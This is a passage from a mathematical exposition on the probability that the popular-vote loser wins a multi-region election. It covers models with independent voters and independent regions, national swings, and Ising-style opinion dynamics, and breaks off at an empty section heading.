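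Feix and colleagues at first found it strange, but also reassuring, that such different models agreed so well. They expected a more realistic distribution, somewhere between the two, to give a similar answer. In their figures for the 2000 US election, the Democratic share was between 45% and 55% in 21 of 50 states, with fewer states further out on either side. That looks more like a wide bell curve than an even spread, which suggests that the chance of a reversal with three independent regions that vary in this way is closer to 16% than to 12.5%.

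### The objection that both models assume an even contest

Neither model has a favourite, but many real elections have a clear favourite. Feix and colleagues raise this objection themselves. In 2002, they counted only four reversals in US presidential elections since 1824, well below the rate their models predict. They distinguish clear elections, where one candidate has more than about 52% of the vote and the regions usually enlarge the lead, from close ones, where the margin is under three points. They say both models describe only "extremely tied elections".

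When voters choose independently, the popular vote is usually nearly tied. In a country of three regions, each with a million voters who each toss a coin, the popular margin is under 0.12 percentage points in about 95% of elections. The popular vote is usually less close in the independent-region model with three regions, where the popular-vote winner gets more than 52% in 91% of elections. Even in reversals, the popular-vote winner averages 54.2%, or 50.8% if support ranges only from 40% to 60%. With many regions, the national result is closer to 50% because regional differences partly cancel.

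In both models, however, each candidate is equally likely to win before anyone votes. This weaker property is enough to make the objection serious. The figures of 12.5% and 16.2% apply to contests without a favourite, so we shouldn't expect either to match the share of reversals among all elections. With three regions, though, a slight favourite raises the chance a little, to at most 13.3% in Feix and colleagues' version with a favourite.

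Feix and colleagues reply by comparing their models only with close elections. They list the ten closest US presidential elections from 1824 to 2000, which had popular-vote margins of 0.1 to 3.1 percentage points. Three of them, in 1876, 1888 and 2000, were reversals. In their models, the chance of a reversal with many regions is between 16% and 21%, which implies about two reversals in ten elections, so they consider the models "quite reasonable".

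The comparison is fair, but ten elections are too few to test the models well. If the true chance of a reversal in a close election were 10%, three or more reversals in ten would happen 7% of the time. If it were 50%, three or fewer would happen 17% of the time. The count also depends on how one treats the disputed 1960 election, which is on the list.

Another defence is that nobody meant these models as forecasts. Gehrlein and Lepelley argue that an even balance between candidates exaggerates the probability of voting paradoxes, so a paradox that is rare under these assumptions must be very rare in practice. They make this argument for elections with three candidates, where it works well for some paradoxes. For example, they report that under both IC and IAC, the probability that plurality voting ranks the candidates in exactly the reverse of the order given by pairwise majority votes is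 little more than 1%.

The argument is weaker for reversals, because a chance of one in eight or one in six is too large to show that they are rare in practice. Reversals are also not always most likely in an even contest. If a country's regional differences are stable and the popular vote is likely to fall inside its reversal interval, a reversal is the expected result.

Gehrlein and Lepelley also value simple models because they let researchers change one thing at a time and check the result exactly. In the three-region case, the algebra shows that the chance of a reversal depends on the shape of the regional distribution but not on its width. A simulation fitted to past elections would change both at once.

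Andrew Gelman and other empirical researchers make a similar criticism, that such models have little support in election data. De Mouzon, Laurent and colleagues (2020) reply in *"One Man, One Vote" Part 1* by distinguishing between predicting results under current voting patterns and judging an electoral system on neutral grounds. Feix and colleagues likewise describe their approach as a "veil of ignorance". They prefer to treat every state alike over a long enough period, because a state that leans left today may lean right in a century. That makes sense when choosing a rule meant to last for centuries, but a party preparing for next year's election already knows which regions are its strongholds.

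## How the number of regions changes the chance

A reversal is somewhat more likely with an odd number of regions greater than three than with three. The table gives the chance of a reversal and the chance that the candidates win the same number of regions, for regions of equal size and weight with very many voters in each.

| Equal regions | Tied count | Reversal, independent voters | Reversal, independent regions |
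|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0% | 16.2% | 12.5% |
| 4 | 37.5% | 4.2% | 2.1% |
| 5 | 0% | 18.1% | 14.3% |
| Very many | near 0% | 20.6% | 16.7% |

Feix and colleagues calculated the figures for three, four and five regions. For each larger number of regions, they simulated a million elections, and the results suggested limits of about 20.5% and 16.5%. The exact limits are slightly higher. According to de Mouzon and colleagues, May had already proved in 1948 that the limit for independent regions is 1/6.

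The same derivation gives the independent-region figures for any number of regions N. Each lead, measured as a fraction of the largest possible lead, is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. If the winner carries k regions, a reversal occurs when the leads in the N − k lost regions add up to more than the leads in the k won regions. If we replace each lead v in a lost region with 1 − v, which is also equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, the condition becomes that N random numbers between 0 and 1 add up to less than N − k.

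With five regions, 20 of the 32 patterns of regional winners are three-to-two splits, and five random numbers add up to less than 2 with probability 27/120. Another 10 patterns are four-to-one splits, and the numbers add up to less than 1 with probability 1/120. The chance of a reversal is therefore:

20/32 × 27/120 + 10/32 × 1/120 = 55/384 ≈ 14.3%

Over 98% of these reversals come from three-to-two splits. The same method gives 15.0% for seven regions and 15.4% for nine. With N regions, the chance is roughly 12/N percentage points below the limit, so with 51 equal regions the gap is about a quarter of a point.

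The chance doesn't fall as regions are added, although Feix and colleagues' intuition was that it would, since random differences should average out. They attribute the lasting chance to the perfect symmetry between the candidates. When neither is the favourite, a candidate's lead in votes and lead in regions both typically grow in proportion to √N. The random mismatch between the two leads grows at the same rate, so it remains large enough for a candidate to be ahead in votes but behind in regions.

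### Even numbers and ties

With four regions, a candidate needs three to win outright. A reversal requires the popular-vote winner's lead in one region to exceed the other candidate's combined leads in the other three. This happens in 1 in 12 three-to-one splits if voters are independent, and in 1 in 24 if only the regions are independent. It cannot happen if each region has only three voters, because carrying three regions takes at least six of the twelve votes.

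Ties, which do not count as reversals, account for most of the gap between even and odd numbers of regions. When N, the number of regions, is large and even, the chance of a tie is approximately √(2/(πN)), so halving it takes four times as many regions. The chance is about 8% with 100 regions and 3% with 650.

However, an even number of regions does not protect the majority. If a coin toss settles every tie, the candidate with fewer votes wins half of the tied elections. With four regions, this adds 18.75 percentage points to the chance that the popular-vote winner loses, raising it to 22.9% for independent voters and 20.8% for independent regions. Both figures are higher than for any odd number of regions. With 50 regions and independent voters, about 15% of elections are reversals, and the popular-vote loser wins by coin toss in nearly another 6%.

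### A formula for many regions

With many independent regions, the chance of a reversal depends on a single property of the regional leads. Let M be candidate A's lead in a region, negative if A loses there. Suppose M has the same distribution in every region and is symmetric around zero, so neither candidate is the favourite. Let σ be the standard deviation of M, and E|M| the average size of the lead, whoever holds it.

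A's national lead in votes is the sum of the N values of M. A's lead in regions is the sum of their signs, counting +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The first sum has variance Nσ² and the second has variance N. Multiplying M by its own sign gives |M|, so the covariance of the two sums is N × E|M|. We get their correlation by dividing the covariance by both standard deviations:

ρ = N·E|M| / (σ√N × √N) = E|M|/σ

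By the central limit theorem, the two sums together approach a joint normal distribution as N grows. As in the three-region calculation, their signs then differ with probability:

arccos(ρ)/π

The arccosine comes from the angle between two lines through the centre of a round cloud of points on a flat surface. The cloud has the same density in every direction from the centre. Any two normal quantities with average zero and correlation ρ can be represented, after rescaling, by a point's positions along the two lines, if the lines meet at an angle θ where cos θ = ρ. The positions have opposite signs when the point falls in one of two wedges, each with angle θ. Together the wedges cover 2θ of the full turn of 2π, so they contain θ/π of the points.

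The next table applies the formula to several distributions of regional leads.

| Leads in the regions | ρ | Chance of a reversal |
|---|---|---|
| All the same size | 1 | 0% |
| Evenly spread (independent regions) | √3/2 ≈ 0.866 | 16.7% |
| Bell curve (independent voters) | √(2/π) ≈ 0.798 | 20.6% |
| 50 points in one region in ten, 5 points elsewhere | 0.575 | 30.5% |
| 50 points in one region in a hundred, half a point elsewhere | 0.198 | 43.7% |

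We can also write the formula without σ. Let c be the standard deviation of the size of the leads, |M|, divided by their average size. Then ρ equals 1/√(1 + c²), and the chance of a reversal is arctan(c)/π. As with three regions, the chance depends only on the relative variation in the size of the leads.

As this variation increases, the chance approaches 1/2. A small share of very lopsided regions then determines the popular vote, while the many close regions determine who wins more regions, so the two results are almost independent. The approximation holds only if there are enough regions for even the lopsided ones to be numerous, which means thousands of regions in the last row of the table.

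We can make a rough comparison with real leads using Feix and colleagues' tally of Democratic vote shares by state in 2000, which groups the states into five-point bands. If we place each state at the middle of its band, and the three states above 60% at 62.5%, ρ is about 0.79. If the states had been equal in size and each equally likely to go either way, the chance of a reversal would have been about 21%, close to the figure for a bell curve.

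The formula also covers a model that Hinich, Mickelsen and Ordeshook introduced in *The electoral college vs. a direct vote* (1975). They drew each region's vote share from a beta distribution, a family of distributions between 0 and 1. When neither candidate is favoured, a single parameter a sets the shape, and the density at a share p is proportional to [p(1 − p)] to the power a − 1. When a is 1, every share is equally likely, as in the independent-region model. Values above 1 concentrate the shares around 50%, and the distribution approaches a bell curve as a grows. Values below 1 make lopsided regions more common than close ones.

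With many regions, the arccosine formula gives a chance of 16.7% when a is 1, 18.3% when a is 2 and 19.6% when a is 5. As a grows without limit, the chance approaches the 20.595% that de Mouzon and colleagues report from the 1975 paper. The chance is 14.3% when a is 1/2 and falls towards zero as a approaches zero, because nearly every region is then almost unanimous, so the leads are nearly equal. Strong regional loyalties therefore do not in themselves make reversals more likely, but they do when they are much stronger in some regions than in others.

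All these figures assume that regions vary independently, so they do not allow for a national swing that moves every region the same way.

### The dispute over the limit

For a few years it was unclear whether the published limit of 16.5% for independent regions was right. In 2007 Wilson and Pritchard calculated the chance with their volume-computing software and found 61/384, or 15.9%, for five regions, 20.4% for seven and 27.0% for nine. Feix and colleagues had 55/384 for five regions. Since the chance had already passed 16.5% and was still rising, Wilson and Pritchard thought that limit unlikely.

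The inequalities printed in their paper require a candidate to have at least half of the votes in each region the candidate carries, but they omit a maximum, so they allow a candidate to receive more votes than the region has voters. This makes no difference with three or four regions, because the winner of a reversal then loses only one region, and the winner's leads in the others must add up to less than the opponent's lead in that one. With five regions, the winner can lose two, and the opponent's combined lead in those two can offset an impossibly large lead for the winner in another region.

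Without the maximum, the calculation reproduces Wilson and Pritchard's figures for five, six, seven and nine regions, but for 51 regions it gives a probability above 100%, which is impossible. With the maximum, the chances for five, seven and nine regions are 14.3%, 15.0% and 15.4%.

Feix's co-authors Lepelley, Merlin and Rouet answered the challenge in *Three ways to compute accurately the probability of the referendum paradox* (2011), which explained the origin of the disagreement and proposed further analytical methods for computing the probability. The limit of 1/6 still holds, since it follows from May's proof and from the arccosine formula.

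### The size of the defeated majority

The chance of a reversal doesn't measure how large the losing majority was. Beisbart and Bovens (2011), in *Minimizing the threat of a positive majority deficit in two-tier voting systems*, argue that it is better for a small majority to lose than a large one. They therefore study the majority deficit, which is the number of voters in the majority minus the number who agree with the outcome. It is zero when the majority wins, and equals the popular-vote winner's lead when there is a reversal. In the 2000 US election it was 543,895, Gore's popular-vote lead over Bush.

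Beisbart and Bovens assume independent voters and look for the number of equal regions that makes the mean majority deficit largest or smallest. They rely on an earlier theorem about decisive voters, who could change the outcome by changing their own vote. Under this theorem, the mean majority deficit is half the difference between the sum of all voters' chances of being decisive in a direct vote and the same sum in the two-stage vote. This works because, when every vote is a fair coin toss, each sum equals the average number of voters who agree with the outcome minus the average number who disagree.

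We can check this with the nine-voter country. In a direct vote, each voter is decisive when the other eight split evenly, which happens with probability 70/256, so the nine voters' probabilities add up to 2.461. In three regions of three, a voter decides the region half of the time and the region decides the election half of the time, so the probabilities add up to 9/4, or 2.25. Half the difference between these totals is the average deficit over all elections, 0.105 votes. This matches the 10.5% chance of a reversal found earlier, because every reversal among nine voters has a deficit of exactly one vote.

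If the number of voters is odd, the mean deficit is largest when the number of regions is close to the square root of the number of voters. For 81 voters it is 0.57 votes with nine regions of nine, but 0.46 with three regions of 27 or 27 regions of three. The same division also allows the smallest winning vote. Beisbart and Bovens showed that the curve of mean deficit against number of regions is level at the square root, and they plotted many cases to confirm that it has a maximum there, but they did not prove this for every number of voters.

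For an even number of voters, the worst divisions have either two regions or two voters in each region. In this model a tie counts as a "no", so a region of two voters votes "yes" only if both voters do. Settling ties by a coin toss instead does not change the mean deficit.

In a large country the mean deficit soon stops depending on the number of regions. With 100 million voters, it is about 530 votes for three regions, 1,000 for four, 640 for five and 790 for 51. From about 100 regions up to a million, it stays close to:

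½√n × (√(2/π) − 2/π) ≈ 806 votes

Small even numbers of regions do badly because of ties. Going from four regions to five leaves a region's chance of being decisive at 3/8, but each voter is more likely to decide the result in their own region because the regions are smaller. Beisbart and Bovens recommend the smallest possible odd number of regions. They acknowledge that voters may feel more involved when they vote in a region they identify with, and that a board of representatives has to be a suitable size for discussion. The majority deficit gives little reason to prefer one moderately large number of regions over another.

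Their recommendation depends on comparing divisions under the same assumption, and the resulting vote deficits are far too small to describe real elections. With many regions and 100 million independent voters, a candidate who wins with fewer votes trails by only about 3,900 on average, less than a hundredth of Gore's lead.

### Miscounted votes

A reversal can happen when officials count every vote correctly. Two-stage elections are also more sensitive to mistakes, but this is a separate problem that depends differently on the number of regions. Heilman (2021), in *Designing Stable Elections*, surveys work on how often the outcome changes if each vote has a small, independent chance ε of going to the wrong candidate. For independent voters the chance is about:

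- (2/π) × √ε in a direct vote
- (2/π)^(3/2) × √51 × √ε with 51 equal regions

Errors in votes are about 5.7 times as likely to change the outcome of an election with 51 regions as the outcome of a direct vote. If one vote in 100,000 is wrong, errors change the outcome of about 0.2% of direct votes and 1.1% of elections with 51 regions. In a simulation Heilman reports, which uses the sizes of the US states from the 2010 census, errors were still more than four times as likely to change the result as in a direct vote.

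The factor of 5.7 arises because errors can change the winner in any of 51 regions, and each region decides the national result about 11% of the time, when the other 50 split evenly (51 × 0.112 ≈ 5.7). Errors are about as likely to change the winner in one region as in a direct national vote, because when there are many voters, that chance depends on the error rate and hardly at all on the number of voters. This calculation assumes that errors are rare enough to change the winner in at most one region.

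As the number of regions (N) grows, the chance of a reversal levels off, but the chance that random errors change the outcome keeps growing in proportion to √N, as long as errors are rare enough. With 650 equal regions, errors would be about 20 times as likely to change the outcome as in a direct vote. Heilman cites a 2005 proof by Mossel, O'Donnell and Oleszkiewicz that, for large electorates, no rule that gives both candidates an equal chance and every voter only a small influence is noticeably more stable against random errors than a direct majority vote.

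Assuming that people vote independently makes national elections unrealistically close, so Heilman also lists how few changed votes could have altered past US results. In 2004 Bush won the election and led the popular vote by about three million, but he would have lost if 59,301 votes in Ohio had changed. In 2000 the popular-vote winner lost, but 269 changed votes in Florida would have made him president. The election of 1880 is an exception because the popular vote would have been easier to reverse than the electoral vote. The popular margin was only about 2,000 votes, although historians disagree about the exact figure, so roughly 1,000 changes could have reversed a direct vote. Changing the electoral result would have taken 8,416 across five states.

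## When opinion moves together across the country

A recession or a scandal can move opinion everywhere at once, so a candidate who does well in one region is more likely to do well in the others. Models in which regions vary independently leave this out. The common-leaning model is the simplest way to include it. It draws one support level p for the whole country, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely, and each voter then chooses candidate A with probability p.

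In the urn model, the whole country now draws from one urn instead of one per region. The correlation between any two votes is therefore 1/3, even when the voters live in different regions. Any difference from the results of the independent-region model comes from this correlation between regions.

De Mouzon and colleagues call this model IAC or the Shapley–Shubik model and trace it to papers published in 1974 and 1976. They believe they were the first to use it to calculate the chance of a reversal. Owen had applied it to the Electoral College in 1975, but to measure voters' power.

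### Nine voters again

With three regions of three voters, 54 voting patterns are reversals, and in each of them the winner has four votes and the loser five. By the earlier ranking argument, now applied to the whole country, A's national total is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 9, so A gets exactly four votes with probability 1/10. There are 126 equally likely ways to choose which four of the nine people vote for A, so each of these patterns has probability 1/10 × 1/126 = 1/1260. The same is true of each pattern in which A gets five votes.

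The chance of a reversal is therefore 54/1260, or 4.3%. It was 10.5% with independent voters and 9.4% with independent regions.

The drop from 10.5% to 4.3% is entirely due to five-to-four results becoming less common. Independent voters produce such a result in 49.2% of elections, but voters with a common leaning do so in only 20%. The share of five-to-four elections that are reversals is 21.4% for both kinds of voters, because all patterns with the same national total are equally likely, and A wins in 27 of the 126 patterns that give A four votes.

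### The chance in larger electorates

For three regions of n voters each, a voting pattern that gives A a total of k votes has probability k!(3n − k)!/(3n + 1)!. The chance of a reversal is the sum of these probabilities over all patterns that produce one. De Mouzon and colleagues grouped the patterns by the number of votes A gets in each region, which still leaves about 21 billion combinations when n is 10,001. When n is 100 million, there are about 10²² even after using the symmetry between regions.

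They made the sum manageable by leaving out combinations with a probability below 10⁻²⁵, which reduced the largest case to about 10¹² terms, and by dividing the work among up to 50 processor cores. The table gives some of their results, along with the nine-voter case.

| Voters per region (n) | Chance of a reversal | Chance × √n |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.3% | 0.0742 |
| 101 | 1.28% | 0.1290 |
| 1,001 | 0.413% | 0.1307 |
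| 100,001 | 0.0414% | 0.1309 |
| 1,000,001 | 0.0131% | 0.1309 |
| 100,000,001 | 0.00131% | 0.1309 |

The chance is close to 0.1309/√n once each region has a few hundred voters, so making the regions a hundred times larger divides the chance by ten.

In the published version of their paper, de Mouzon and colleagues conjecture the limit of 0.1309 based on these calculations. They prove the weaker results that the chance is at least a constant multiple of 1/√n and that it becomes small compared with (ln n)^1.5/√n, where ln is the natural logarithm.

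The lower bound comes from counting nearly tied elections. The most likely reversal for a given winner has all three regions within a vote or two of a tie, and its probability is about 0.37/n². Other reversals in which every region is within roughly √n votes of a tie have probabilities of the same order. There are on the order of n^1.5 of these, so their total probability is of order n^1.5/n², or 1/√n.

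For the upper bound, they also had to limit the contribution of more lopsided reversals, which are far more numerous but individually much less likely. Their method overestimates this contribution by a logarithmic factor. They showed how to make the factor grow more and more slowly, but could not remove it. Kaniovski and Zaigraev later studied large electorates in a more general setting in *Asymptotic probability of majority inversion under a general binomial voting model* (2022).

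### Why the chance tends to zero

As the number of voters in each region grows, the chance of a reversal tends to zero, however many regions there are and whatever their relative sizes and weights. De Mouzon and colleagues credit this result to Kazuya Kikuchi, who in 2018 sent them a proof they call "short, elegant and assumption-free".

If the common leaning p, the probability that any given voter chooses A, is 51%, A is almost certain to win every region, and therefore the popular vote, once the regions have enough voters. The same is true at 50.1%, but the regions need more voters. A reversal is likely only if p is so close to 50% that random variation between individual voters can still change who wins a region. That range of p shrinks toward zero as the regions grow.

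The argument works for any distribution of p that gives zero probability to exactly 50%, not only one where every value is equally likely. It doesn't apply to the independent-voter model, where p is always exactly 50%. In that model, the chance of a reversal with three regions stays at 16.2% however large the regions are.

### Where 0.1309 comes from

To find the limit, we measure how close the common leaning, p, has to be to 50%. In region i, A's share of the vote is p + eᵢ, where eᵢ is the sampling error. When p is close to 1/2, the standard deviation of eᵢ is 1/(2√n).

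A reversal occurs when 1/2 lies between A's mean and median regional shares. The mean share is p plus the mean error, and the median share is p plus the median error, so a reversal occurs when p falls between 1/2 minus the mean error and 1/2 minus the median error. Since p is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, the chance of this is the width of that interval, which is the gap between the mean and median errors. The overall chance of a reversal is the average size of that gap.

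To calculate this average for three regions, we measure the errors in standard deviations, so that each follows a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, and find each error's distance from the mean of the three. The highest error is above the mean and the lowest is below it, so their distances add up to the range, the highest error minus the lowest. Subtracting the range from the sum of all three distances leaves the distance from the median to the mean.

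- An error minus the mean of the three has variance 2/3. The average size of a normal quantity centred on zero is √(2/π) times its standard deviation, so the average distance is √(2/3) × √(2/π). Three of these add up to 2√(3/π), or 1.954.
- The range of three numbers is half the sum of the three differences between pairs. The difference between two errors has variance 2 and average size 2/√π, so the average range is 3/√π, or 1.693.
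- The average gap between the mean and the median is therefore 2√(3/π) − 3/√π, or 0.262.

Since 3/√π equals √3 × √(3/π), we can write this gap as 2√(3/π) × (1 − √3/2). Multiplying by the standard deviation of the errors, 1/(2√n), cancels the 2 and gives the chance of a reversal:

√(3/π) × (1 − √3/2) / √n ≈ 0.130921/√n

For regions of ten million voters, de Mouzon and colleagues computed √n times the chance as 0.1309206, which agrees to six decimal places.

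The derivation assumes that the errors are exactly normal and have the same spread for every p. Both assumptions are good approximations when n is large and p is near 50%. Standard bounds on random errors show that reversals contribute almost nothing when p is further from 50%, so one can turn the argument into a proof of the limit.

### More regions with a common leaning

The same reasoning works for any odd number of equal regions. De Mouzon and colleagues used simulations to estimate the constant that replaces 0.1309, and found 0.1155 for five regions, 0.0417 for 51 and 0.0298 for 101. The constant decreases as regions are added, which seems to contradict the earlier result that more regions make reversals slightly more likely.

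The decrease arises because they hold the number of voters per region fixed, so a country with more regions also has more voters. With V voters nationwide, their constants imply a chance of about 0.227/√V for three regions, 0.258/√V for five and 0.298/√V for 51. Dividing a fixed number of voters into more regions therefore raises the chance a little, and with many regions it approaches 0.301/√V.

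For 100 million voters in 51 equal regions, the chance that the candidate with fewer votes wins is about 0.003%, or one election in 34,000. The chance is this low because the model is unrealistic in two ways. It produces too many landslides, with the winner getting at least 75% of the vote in half of all elections and less than 51% in only 2%. It also makes the regions almost identical, because they differ only through sampling error, which has a standard deviation of 0.035 percentage points in a region of two million voters.

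De Mouzon and colleagues relax the assumption about landslides by drawing the common leaning, p, evenly from a narrower range, 1/2 − δ to 1/2 + δ. Setting δ = 0 gives the independent-voter model, and δ = 1/2 gives the common-leaning model. In a million simulated elections with 51 regions of about two million voters each, the chance of a reversal fell from around 20% at δ = 0 to 4% at δ = 0.00037. At that value, p ranges from 49.963% to 50.037%, and the correlation between any two votes is less than 0.0000002.

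The gap between the mean and the median explains this result too. With 51 regions of that size, the gap averages about 0.003 percentage points. The common leaning is spread evenly over a range of 0.074 points, so it falls in the gap about 4% of the time. Narrowing that range makes reversals more likely, because it makes the popular vote closer without changing the differences between regions. In the independent-region model, narrowing the range made no difference.

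Correlation between voters affects how often results are close, so it also affects the chance that a single vote decides an election. *Correlation, partitioning and the probability of casting a decisive vote* (Le Breton, Lepelley and Smaoui, 2016) estimates this chance for a class of models that includes both independent voters and voters with a common leaning. In a direct vote with V voters, where V is odd, one voter is decisive if the others split evenly. With a common leaning, the chance is exactly 1/V, because the number of other voters who choose A is equally likely to be anything from 0 to V − 1. With independent voters, it is about √(2/(πV)). For 100 million voters, the chance is one in 100 million with a common leaning and about one in 12,500 with independent voters.

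### A national swing with regional differences

A more realistic model needs opinion that moves nationally and regions that differ by more than sampling error. Suppose there are N equal regions, and that A's share in region i, in percentage points, is:

50 + T + Sᵢ

T is a national swing shared by all regions, and Sᵢ is region i's difference from the national level. All are independent and normally distributed with an average of zero. T has standard deviation τ, and each Sᵢ has standard deviation s. Regions are large enough for sampling error to be negligible.

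Geruso and colleagues use a similar model of US elections. In some versions, they add shocks shared by states with something in common, such as their region or the proportion of residents with a college degree. No formula gives the results in the actual Electoral College under these assumptions, so they simulate 100,000 elections for each version. With equal regions, we can derive an approximate formula.

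As with the sampling errors, a reversal requires T to fall in an interval whose width is the gap between the mean and the median of the regional differences. We can estimate how wide this gap usually is, and then how likely T is to fall in it:

1. The mean of N regional differences has variance s²/N. When N is large, their median has variance of about (π/2) × s²/N, so it varies more than the mean.
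2. For normal quantities, the gap between median and mean is independent of the mean itself. The variance of the median is therefore the variance of the mean plus the variance of the gap, which makes the latter (π/2 − 1) × s²/N. Its square root, the standard deviation of the gap, is 0.756 × s/√N.
3. The average size of the gap is √(2/π) times this, or 0.603 × s/√N.
4. If s/√N is small compared with τ, the interval lies near the centre of the distribution of T, where the density is about 1/(τ√(2π)), or 0.399/τ.

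Multiplying the average width by the density gives the chance of a reversal:

0.24 × s / (τ√N)

For example, with 51 regions, s = 10 points and τ = 6 points, the mean and the median differ by 0.84 points on average. Each one-point interval near the centre of the distribution of T contains about 6.6% of elections, so the chance of a reversal is 0.84 × 6.6%, or about 5.6%.

This approximation fails when the national swing is small, but the arccosine formula gives a version that still works. A's mean share varies with variance τ² + s²/N, and the median share equals the mean share plus the independent gap. The chance that they fall on opposite sides of 50% is:

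arctan(0.756 × s / √(Nτ² + s²)) / π

In the example this gives 5.4%, slightly less than the simpler formula gives. If τ is zero, s cancels and the chance is 20.6%, as for independent voters. The table shows how the chance changes as the national swing grows, with 51 regions and s = 10 points. It also gives the share of elections in which the popular margin is under two points.

| Standard deviation of the national swing | Popular margin under 2 points | Reversal |
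|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 52% | 20.6% |
| 1 point | 44% | 17.5% |
| 3 points | 24% | 9.8% |
| 6 points | 13% | 5.4% |
| 12 points | 7% | 2.8% |

National correlation makes reversals rarer only because it makes close elections rarer, and the two become rarer at almost the same rate. The national swing moves the mean and the median together, so the gap between them doesn't change. In this model the gap is also independent of the popular vote, so among elections with the same popular margin, the chance of a reversal is the same whatever τ is. Some reversals have margins above two points, so dividing the reversal column by the close-election column does not give the chance of a reversal in a close election.

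Geruso and colleagues find something similar with their more detailed models of American elections. Their assumptions about whether and how states move together have little effect on the chance of a reversal in a close election, although they do affect how often the simulated elections are close.

Correlation that stops at regional borders has no such effect, because s cancels when there is no national swing. Correlation across the country has a large effect even when it is small, because regional differences partly cancel in the national result and a national swing does not. When A's average support is 50%, the correlation between two votes is four times the variance of the support level they share, with support written as a fraction. In the example, this is 0.054 for two voters in the same region and 0.014 for voters in different regions, and the 0.014 is enough to reduce the chance from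 20.6% to 5.4%.

### Many regions, blocs and lasting differences

Once there is a national swing, adding regions makes reversals rarer, which it did not do when regions were independent. With s and τ as in the example, the chance falls from 5.4% with 51 regions to about 1.6% with 651. Random differences between regions average out, so the gap between the mean and the median shrinks, while the typical popular margin stays about the same.

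This assumes that regional differences are independent. If neighbouring regions move together, there are fewer independent differences to cancel out. Suppose the 51 regions form blocs of roughly equal size, and every region in a bloc has the same difference from the national level. With nine such blocs, the chance of a reversal is roughly 10%, about twice the chance with 51 independent regions. Correlation between some regions can therefore make reversals more common, even though correlation across the whole country makes them rarer.

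The formula also averages over many possible patterns of regional differences, but a country may keep much the same pattern for decades. Its chance of a reversal then depends on the gap in that pattern. If both candidates have the same average share of the popular vote and the national swing is six points, a lasting gap of 0.2 points gives a chance of about 1.3%, and a gap of two points gives about 13%.

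Adding regions doesn't necessarily shrink this kind of gap between the mean and the median. If the gap comes from one party's strongholds, dividing each region into several similar ones leaves both unchanged. The chance that the candidate with fewer votes wins falls as 1/√N only if the differences between regions are random and symmetric, as in a bell curve.

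## When voters influence one another

In the models so far, voters share an outside bias, such as a national swing. Votes can also become correlated because people influence those they meet. Physicists study this with models originally built for magnets, in which neighbouring atoms tend to point the same way and heat disturbs the pattern. In the voting version, the atoms are people, pointing the same way means agreeing, and noise replaces heat.

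### How opinions spread across a grid

Biswas and Sen (2017), in *Critical noise can make the minority candidate win*, applied two such models to reversals. In the kinetic exchange model, each person on a square grid has an opinion of +1 (for candidate A), −1 (for B) or 0. Zero covers people who do not vote or who support a third party. Each update has three steps:

1. Pick a person at random, and one of that person's four neighbours.
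2. With probability 1 − p, add the neighbour's opinion to the person's own. With probability p, subtract it.
3. If the result is above +1 or below −1, bring it back to that limit.

A supporter of B who meets a supporter of A becomes neutral with probability 1 − p and otherwise stays with B. Nobody can switch candidates in a single meeting, and a neutral neighbour has no effect.

The noise p is the chance that a meeting pushes someone away from the neighbour's view. When it is low, one candidate gains a large majority everywhere. When p is 1/2, every push is equally likely to go either way, so people end up independent of each other. Between these lies a critical noise level, at about 0.11 to 0.13 on a square grid, where the national majority disappears. Close to it, large clusters of like-minded people form, and neither side dominates for long. (Very high values of p are not random at all.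 Biswas, Annapurna and colleagues (2025), in *Order-disorder-order transitions and winning margins' scaling in kinetic exchange opinion model*, show that above about 0.88 the grid settles into a chequerboard of neighbours who disagree.)

If anyone can meet anyone, the critical value of the noise p is exactly 1/4. Below that value, *Social dynamics through kinetic exchange* (Biswas, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2023) gives A's share of the population minus B's as ±√(1 − 4p)/(1 − p). At p = 0.2 the difference is 0.56 in size, with about 65% of people supporting one candidate, 10% supporting the other and 25% neutral.

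The other model is the Ising model, the standard model of a magnet. In this model, voters cannot be neutral. They tend to match their neighbours, and a parameter called temperature sets how often they disagree with them.

### Measuring the chance of a reversal

Biswas and Sen run each simulation until it settles, then divide the grid into 49 square blocks, close to the number of US states. They replace each block with its majority opinion, a step physicists call coarse graining, and give it the electoral votes of one state. The blocks don't affect which voters interact. The chance of a reversal is the fraction of simulations in which the candidate with fewer supporters wins on electoral votes.

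In one Ising grid, 22,382 people support one candidate and 21,718 the other, but the second candidate carries 25 of the 49 blocks.

Below the critical noise level, the chance that the candidate with fewer votes wins is practically zero in a large population, because the same candidate wins almost everywhere. The chance rises steeply just above that level and then hardly changes as the noise increases further. If the regions have equal weights, it approaches the level for independent voters, which is 20.6% for many regions.

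We can calculate a similar pattern exactly if influence stops at regional borders. *The fate of the square root law for correlated voting* uses the Curie–Weiss model, in which all voters in a region influence one another equally. Suppose there is a large, odd number of equal regions. Below the critical noise, every region settles on a majority of about the same size for one candidate or the other, so ρ in the arccosine formula is 1 and reversals disappear. Well above it, the chance of a reversal is the same as for independent voters. At the critical noise, the density of a suitably scaled lead x is proportional to e to the power −x⁴/12, which has a flatter top and thinner tails than a bell curve. ρ is then 2 to the power −1/4, or 0.841, and the chance of a reversal is 18.2%.

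Biswas and Sen also average the chance of a reversal over a range of noise levels. They get about 12% for the Ising model, using temperatures from zero to twice the critical temperature, and about 10% for the kinetic exchange model. They compare these averages with the roughly 7% of US presidential elections that were reversals, and conclude that more may occur. The comparison is weak because the chance is near zero below the critical point and roughly constant above it, so the average mostly depends on how much of the chosen range lies above that point. Extending the Ising range to three times the critical temperature would raise the average from 12% to about 16%.

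### Larger leads near the critical point

Interaction between voters has more effect on how large a lead can be reversed. When voters are independent, reversals happen only if the lead is a small multiple of √V, where V is the number of votes for the two candidates. For 100 million votes, √V is 10,000, far below Gore's lead in 2000.

Near the critical point, whole clusters of voters lean the same way, so the lead varies more. Biswas and Sen find that their curves for grids of different sizes coincide if they divide the lead by V^0.7 in the Ising model or V^0.72 in the kinetic exchange model, where V is the number of votes. For 100 million votes, V^0.72 is about 575,000.

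Biswas and Sen then place the reversals of 1876, 1888, 2000 and 2016 on these curves. Under random voting, the chance of a reversal with leads of that size is practically zero in all four cases. In the Ising model, there is a clear chance in 1888 and 2000 but almost none in 1876 and 2016. In the kinetic exchange model, all four reversals are possible, although 2016 only barely. They attribute part of this improvement to the neutral opinion, since real electorates include many people who vote for neither main candidate.

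### The number of blocks and the population

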